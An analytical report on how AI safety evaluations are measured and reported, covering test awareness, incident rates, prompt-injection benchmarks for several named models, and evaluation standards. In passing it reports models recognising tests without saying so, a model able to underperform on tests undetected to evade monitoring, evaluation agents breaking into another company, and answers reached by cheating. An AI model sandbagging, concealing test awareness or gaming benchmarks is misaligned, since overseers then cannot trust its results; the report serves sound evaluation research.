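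More recent models show that written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether a model recognizes a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor but could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of test transcripts, based on its internal activity. Anthropic calls the rates of test awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5 significant and "not always verbalized", and reports significantly more verbalized awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.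 A fall in stated awareness could therefore mean that a model notices fewer tests or that it writes less about them.

Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations, and its rates on the other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. If a model classifies conversations as tests equally often in both settings, and in the same kinds of conversation, any effect on its behaviour will change both rates equally. Evaluators cannot rely on replay for dangers that rarely come up in real conversations, because they have to invent those situations, which makes them easier to recognise as tests.

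### What incident reports can establish

A confirmed incident, like a successful attack in red teaming, shows that something can happen. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with strict new controls on training and evaluation.

Turning incidents into a rate takes more information. If a system handles N requests, a share r of them lead to harm, and each harmful case has a probability d of being discovered and reported, the expected number of reports is

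K = N × r × d, so r = K / (N × d).

The same number of publicly known incidents can be consistent with very different rates of harm. Suppose the public knows of 30 cases in a year in which a chatbot helped someone commit fraud. If the chatbot handled 10 billion requests that year and 1 such case in 10 came to light, the harm rate is 3 in 100 million requests. If it handled 100 million requests and 1 case in 1,000 came to light, the rate is 3 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

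When the number of requests is known, confirmed incidents give a minimum rate of harm. Thirty separate, confirmed cases in 10 billion requests mean that at least 3 in a billion led to harm, however many went unnoticed. But an increase in reports may only mean that more people are using the system or that journalists are paying more attention. A developer that monitors its traffic closely can also report more incidents than a careless competitor with a more harmful product.

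Comparing reports from two independent sources can help estimate the chance of detection. Suppose a developer's monitor found 40 cases of fraud, users reported 30, and 12 cases were in both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 30 cases that users reported, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all cases, there were about 100 in total. But if some cases are easy for both to notice and others are hard for both, as seems likely with fraud, the monitor's true detection rate would be lower than 40 percent and the total would be higher than 100.

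Williams and colleagues had an automated system search about 700,000 GPT-5.4 responses for new kinds of misalignment, and it found none. They assumed that the system would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 35,000 (0.00286 percent) would appear about 20 times on average, and would appear fewer than ten times with a probability of only 0.5 percent. If there were up to ten new kinds of behaviour, the chance of missing at least one that common would be at most 5 percent.

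This bound assumes that the system recognises every example of a new behaviour. If it recognised only half, the bound would double to about 1 in 17,500, and if it recognised none, there would be no bound. The researchers' only positive control was calculator hacking, which the search would have found in GPT-5.1 before its release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

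## What published evaluations report and what standards ask for

A reader can calculate an interval for a harm rate only if the evaluator publishes the counts behind it, and most published evaluations omit information the reader needs. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 16 percent, about 71, used statistical tests in their comparisons. Roughly half tested abstract qualities such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness" without a clear and uncontested definition, and 38 percent reused older benchmarks or exams, which models may have memorised.

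A missing test is not always a flaw. If two models score 90 and 50 percent on 1,000 questions, the gap is more than 20 times its standard error, so the difference is clear without a test. If they score 52 and 50 percent, the gap is smaller than its standard error of 2.2 points, and another 1,000 questions could easily reverse the order. The 16 percent figure does not distinguish between these cases.

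Yu and colleagues, who found that most of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed relied on pass rates, also coded each benchmark by the kind of risk it could find. They borrowed a scheme from risk management that sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks | 170 |
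| New examples of known risks, for instance through automated search | 33 |
| Problems documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Risks that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Such coding takes judgement, particularly between the first two rows, but dozens of benchmarks would have to be reclassified to change the overall pattern. For 81 percent of these benchmarks, a clean result covers only dangers that somebody thought of in advance. Yu and colleagues also found that only 36 of the 210 distinguished between degrees of harm, and that 14 of those came with a principled reason for their scale.

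Kaur reviewed nine of the documents that developers publish with new models and found only one endpoint that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. It must be the Claude 2 result, 4 of 328 prompts, because the Claude 2 model card is one of the nine. None of the nine reported how strongly trials were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary. It does not say how many endpoints the documents contain, so the finding cannot be expressed as a percentage.

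Surveys like these miss any analysis that developers ran but did not publish. A developer may know the interval around a harm rate and report only the rate. Analysis may also appear outside a system card, as Miller's clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models did in a methods paper. The surveys therefore measure what an outsider can check, which may be much less than the developer knows. They also give an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every developer uses.

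### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra is better than the surveys would suggest. OpenAI gives 95 percent confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests and explains that attacker models wrote the prompts while trying to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, which is a sensible check on whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks.

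However, the way OpenAI collected the prompts distorts the comparison between models. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10 percent of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. On a test set of only attacks that beat the old model, the old model will fail every time and the new one 10 percent of the time, although neither is safer. OpenAI's second jailbreak test is fairer in this respect because its attackers adapt to whichever model they face. For that test, OpenAI reports how often a model withstands all n attacks, for different values of n.

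The clearest numerical claim in the card concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent. Its written account of the result gives a reader the following:

| Item | What OpenAI states |
|---|---|
| Population | Attacks from its own automated red-teaming system, GPT-Red |
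| Trial unit | One query to the model under attack |
| Counts | Percentages only |
| Interval | None |
| Error rate of the judge | None |
| Rate that would have blocked release | None |

The missing counts matter more for Astra's failure rate than for the improvement. If the percentages are plain shares of queries, they could come, after rounding, from 18 failures in 477 queries before and 1 in 477 after, or from 3,770 and 210 failures in 100,000. The exact 95 percent interval for Astra's failure rate would run from 0.005 to 1.2 percent with the smaller counts and from 0.18 to 0.24 percent with the larger ones. Readers therefore can't tell whether the success rate of attacks on Astra is close to 1 in 500 or might be as high as 1 in 100. The improvement would be convincing either way, because even a split of 18 to 1 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests if the queries were independent.

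Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than its predecessor on harmful requests that combine text and images, but that a decline on hateful content "is not statistically significant". A confidence interval would show how large a decline is consistent with the data, and the improvements need intervals just as much.

OpenAI names a threshold for cybersecurity, which it calls Critical, and concluded that Astra had reached it. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Confirmed examples can establish most of that claim, but showing that it applies to "many" systems requires a count. Concluding that Astra had not reached this level would have required a large test and a positive control. Evaluators would also have had to account for OpenAI's finding that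 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could underperform on tests without detection.

### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. The calculation for clean tests gives an upper bound of 2.3 percent on the success rate, at 95 percent confidence. Attacks could therefore succeed on 23 of every 1,000 hostile pages and still be consistent with this result, so "solved" is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

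On a separate prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on the same model did succeed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 percent | 2.0 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 2.6 percent |
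| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Muse Spark | | 16.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 20.0 percent |

The table's success rates for two numbers of attempts give some indication of how successes are distributed across scenarios. If each attempt independently had a 0.2 percent chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed 3.0 percent of the time. With a 0.5 percent chance, this would rise to 7.2 percent. Both observed rates for fifteen attempts are lower, which suggests that some scenarios are considerably more vulnerable than others.

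The table omits the number of scenarios, which matters more for some comparisons than for others. A test of 100 scenarios per model would almost certainly detect the tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the claim that Opus 5 was the most robust model in the test depends on the difference between 2.0 and 2.6 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this small with separate samples, an evaluator would need about 9,800 scenarios per model. Running both models on the same scenarios would reduce that number.

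Anthropic also relies on a comparison for its overall assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states in its executive summary that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it has no new concerning alignment properties. Applying an earlier verdict to a similar model saves a lot of work, but "not more capable" is a claim of equivalence and needs to be tested as one. An overall comparison can also hide a gain in the one ability that matters for a particular danger.

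### Provisions and their legal force

Several organisations have written standards that would fill some of these gaps. The most detailed on reporting is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities and takes the form of questions about a developer's report. These bear most directly on statistics:

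| Subject | Question in STREAM |
|---|---|
| Sample size | "Does the report state the number of evaluation items?" |
| Uncertainty | "Does the report give uncertainty measures, and specify the number of evaluation runs conducted?" |
| Human labels | "Does the report state the level of agreement between human graders?" |
| Decision rule | "Does the report give 'falsification' conditions for its conclusions, and state whether pre-registered?" |

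Other questions cover the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, how any human baseline was recruited, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. If OpenAI had answered questions like these about its prompt-injection test, most of the empty rows in the Astra table would be filled. The checklist has no question about whether the items are independent or which wider population they represent, so a report could cover every question and still give an interval that is too narrow. McCaslin and colleagues state that they assess the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation itself.

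The US government's guidance is voluntary as well. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, which describes practices for benchmark tests. The draft has three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and "analyzing and reporting results". A separate document, NIST AI 800-3, explains the statistical models for generalized accuracy.

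In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance that builds on the NIST draft. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) tells outside evaluators to define what they want to measure before testing and recommends power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough items. It also states that automated scoring "should be validated against human judgements on a representative sample". This validation gives evaluators the labels they need to correct results for the automated judge's error rate.

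The guidance leaves out red teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave a certain way, trials with human participants, and the interpretation of results. These exclusions cover most safety claims. Evaluators can follow the document closely when testing how well a model answers chemistry questions, but they have to work out which parts still apply if they are measuring how often it helps with fraud.

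NIST has also begun to run its own tests through its AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026. The agency sequesters the test data, keeping them hidden from developers so that models cannot train on the answers. It promises to publish each model's results with "scores, and measures of uncertainty" (NIST, 2026). The programme opened with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so for now the programme is relevant to AI safety mostly as a working example of sequestered testing.

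Keeping the data secret protects a benchmark from contamination but does not make it representative. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* about the programme that results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". Secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions for mistakes, so they must trust NIST to do it.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". In the fraud example, internal validity would mean that the 5 percent is correct for the 400 prompts in the test. External validity would mean that it also holds for real requests, and reproducibility would mean that another evaluator repeating the test would get a similar figure. Signing the Code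 is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act, which is binding law. Other companies must show compliance another way.

| Document | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | None |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | None, and still a draft when NIST announced it |
| NIST's sequestered tests | Performance on unseen data | None, since developers volunteer |
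| International network's guidance | Automated tests by outside evaluators | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models | Voluntary to sign, but tied to binding law |

A legal duty to demonstrate validity does not settle how much evidence is enough. A regulator and a developer could agree that a test must have external validity but disagree about whether 129 scenarios are enough to show it. Similar disputes arose over fingerprint evidence, even though courts had far more studies to consider.

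### Fixing the analysis in advance

*Preregistration* means publishing, before the test, what the evaluator will measure and how the result will affect the decision. Kaur wants developers to register the categories of harm, the smallest rate they intend to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for release.

The case for it is that an evaluator has many choices. Suppose the evaluator of the fraud chatbot could use either of two judges, count borderline responses as harmful or not, and include or exclude non-English requests. These choices give eight possible harm rates. If the true rate were 5 percent under every definition, and the eight estimates varied independently with a standard error of 1.1 points, the lowest would average about 3.5 percent. In practice the estimates would share most of their data, so the bias would be smaller, but it would always favour an evaluator who chose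 which rate to report.

Developers can also change their definitions of danger. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi accuses Anthropic of weakening its threshold for new biological and chemical threats. thezvi says the old threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors, while the new one covers only models that could substitute for scarce human experts, which is harder to do. Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy and a clarification in its system card. thezvi is a severe critic, and a company may have good reasons to refine a vague threshold. A dated public record would still allow this, and it would let readers see whether the wording changed before or after the results came in.

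When evaluators can't fix the prompts in advance, they can preregister the procedure instead: the number of testers, their hours and tools, the success criteria, and the rule for stopping. This applies to red teaming, where testers have to respond to what they find, and to capability tests, where evaluators often have to adjust the prompts to measure what a model can do. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators who refine a test as they go document each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. Evaluators can then run the final version on tasks that weren't used to refine it.

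A more serious worry is that developers will set thresholds they are sure to meet. Suppose a developer registers a plan to release a chatbot if a test of 520 harmful requests shows with 95 percent confidence that it complies with fewer than 5 percent of such requests. The chatbot passes if it gives no more than 17 harmful responses. A chatbot that complies with 2 percent of such requests would pass about 98 percent of the time, and the developer could truthfully announce that it had met a preregistered statistical standard. Yu and colleagues raise a related concern about benchmark scores, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people treat it as a target.

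Preregistration can expose a lax threshold before the result exists, while critics still have time to object, though it can't determine which threshold is right. For critics to judge the threshold, a developer would have to publish both the number and the reasoning behind it, including the loss ratio, for which Kaur's template has a field.

### Publishing counts and allowing re-analysis

Developers have one very good reason to withhold parts of an evaluation, which is that a detailed account of how a model was tested on biological weapons might help someone build one. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

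Developers usually withhold much more than this objection justifies. The danger comes mainly from publishing prompts and responses, and sometimes from publishing success rates for particular attack techniques, from which attackers would learn where to start. Totals are seldom dangerous. For the Claude 2 test, a file with 1,640 rows, each containing a prompt's number and the verdict on one response, would have let anyone calculate the harm rate per response and the correlation within prompts without seeing any of the prompts.

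Limited resources are a better objection to some requirements than to others. Kaur's template has 22 fields, and Kaur argues that laboratories already hold all the data for them. They surely have the number of prompts, responses per prompt and failures, but it is doubtful that they have the rate at which a search succeeds against models that are actually acceptable, which Kaur elsewhere admits is hard to estimate. NAAIMES notes that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and treats it as an open question whether versions of a test that need fewer resources count as good practice. It would be sensible to require the counts from everyone now and reserve the more resource-intensive measurements for claims about catastrophic harm.

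McCaslin and colleagues also describe developers' staff and outside evaluators working under intense pressure to meet release dates, which makes mistakes more likely. Developers correct some of those mistakes afterwards. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 records a correction after 17 days, when Anthropic used a better method of detecting cheating and found nine more web-research answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic marked the nine answers wrong, and the score fell from 74.72 to 74.01 percent. Because Anthropic reported the number of answers it changed, readers can work out that the test had roughly 1,270 questions.

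Both companies deserve credit for publishing these corrections, which were small or concerned performance more than danger. But a correction made after release cannot affect the decision to release. Writing the analysis plan and code before the test would leave less to do and decide in the last week before release.

Independent re-analysis addresses the developer's financial interest in a favourable result, which better statistics cannot do. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Outsiders with access to the data can also catch honest errors. For example, readers can spot the two wrong results in Yu and colleagues' table of expected harms only because the table includes the figures behind them.

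Re-analyzing a developer's verdicts cannot correct flaws in the developer's prompts or judge. If the prompts are too easy or the judge misses half the failures, a second calculation will improve the interval but leave the estimate wrong. For important claims, an outside evaluator therefore needs to relabel a random sample of responses and, ideally, run some new tests on the model.

### A completed reporting form

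A form much shorter than Kaur's would prevent most of the misreadings above. The example below uses the browser-agent result for Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder reports it. The calculated entries assume each scenario is one trial.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Prompt injection fails against Opus 5 in almost every case |
| System tested | Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software |
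| Population | Not stated, beyond "test scenarios" |
| Trial unit | Scenario, with the number of attempts per scenario not stated |
| Counts | 0 successful attacks in 129 scenarios |
| Upper 95 percent bound | 2.3 percent if the scenarios are independent |
| Correlation between scenarios | Not stated. If they were 43 groups of three near-copies, the bound would be 6.7 percent |
| Judge error | Not stated. If the judge missed a quarter of successful attacks, the bound for independent scenarios would be 3.1 percent |
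| Positive control | Not stated. A vulnerable model should fail many of the same scenarios |
| Threshold for release | Not stated |
| Preregistered | Not stated |
| Claim the counts support | With 95 percent confidence, attacks of the kind and strength tested succeed in fewer than 1 in 43 scenarios like these, if the scenarios are independent and the judge is accurate |
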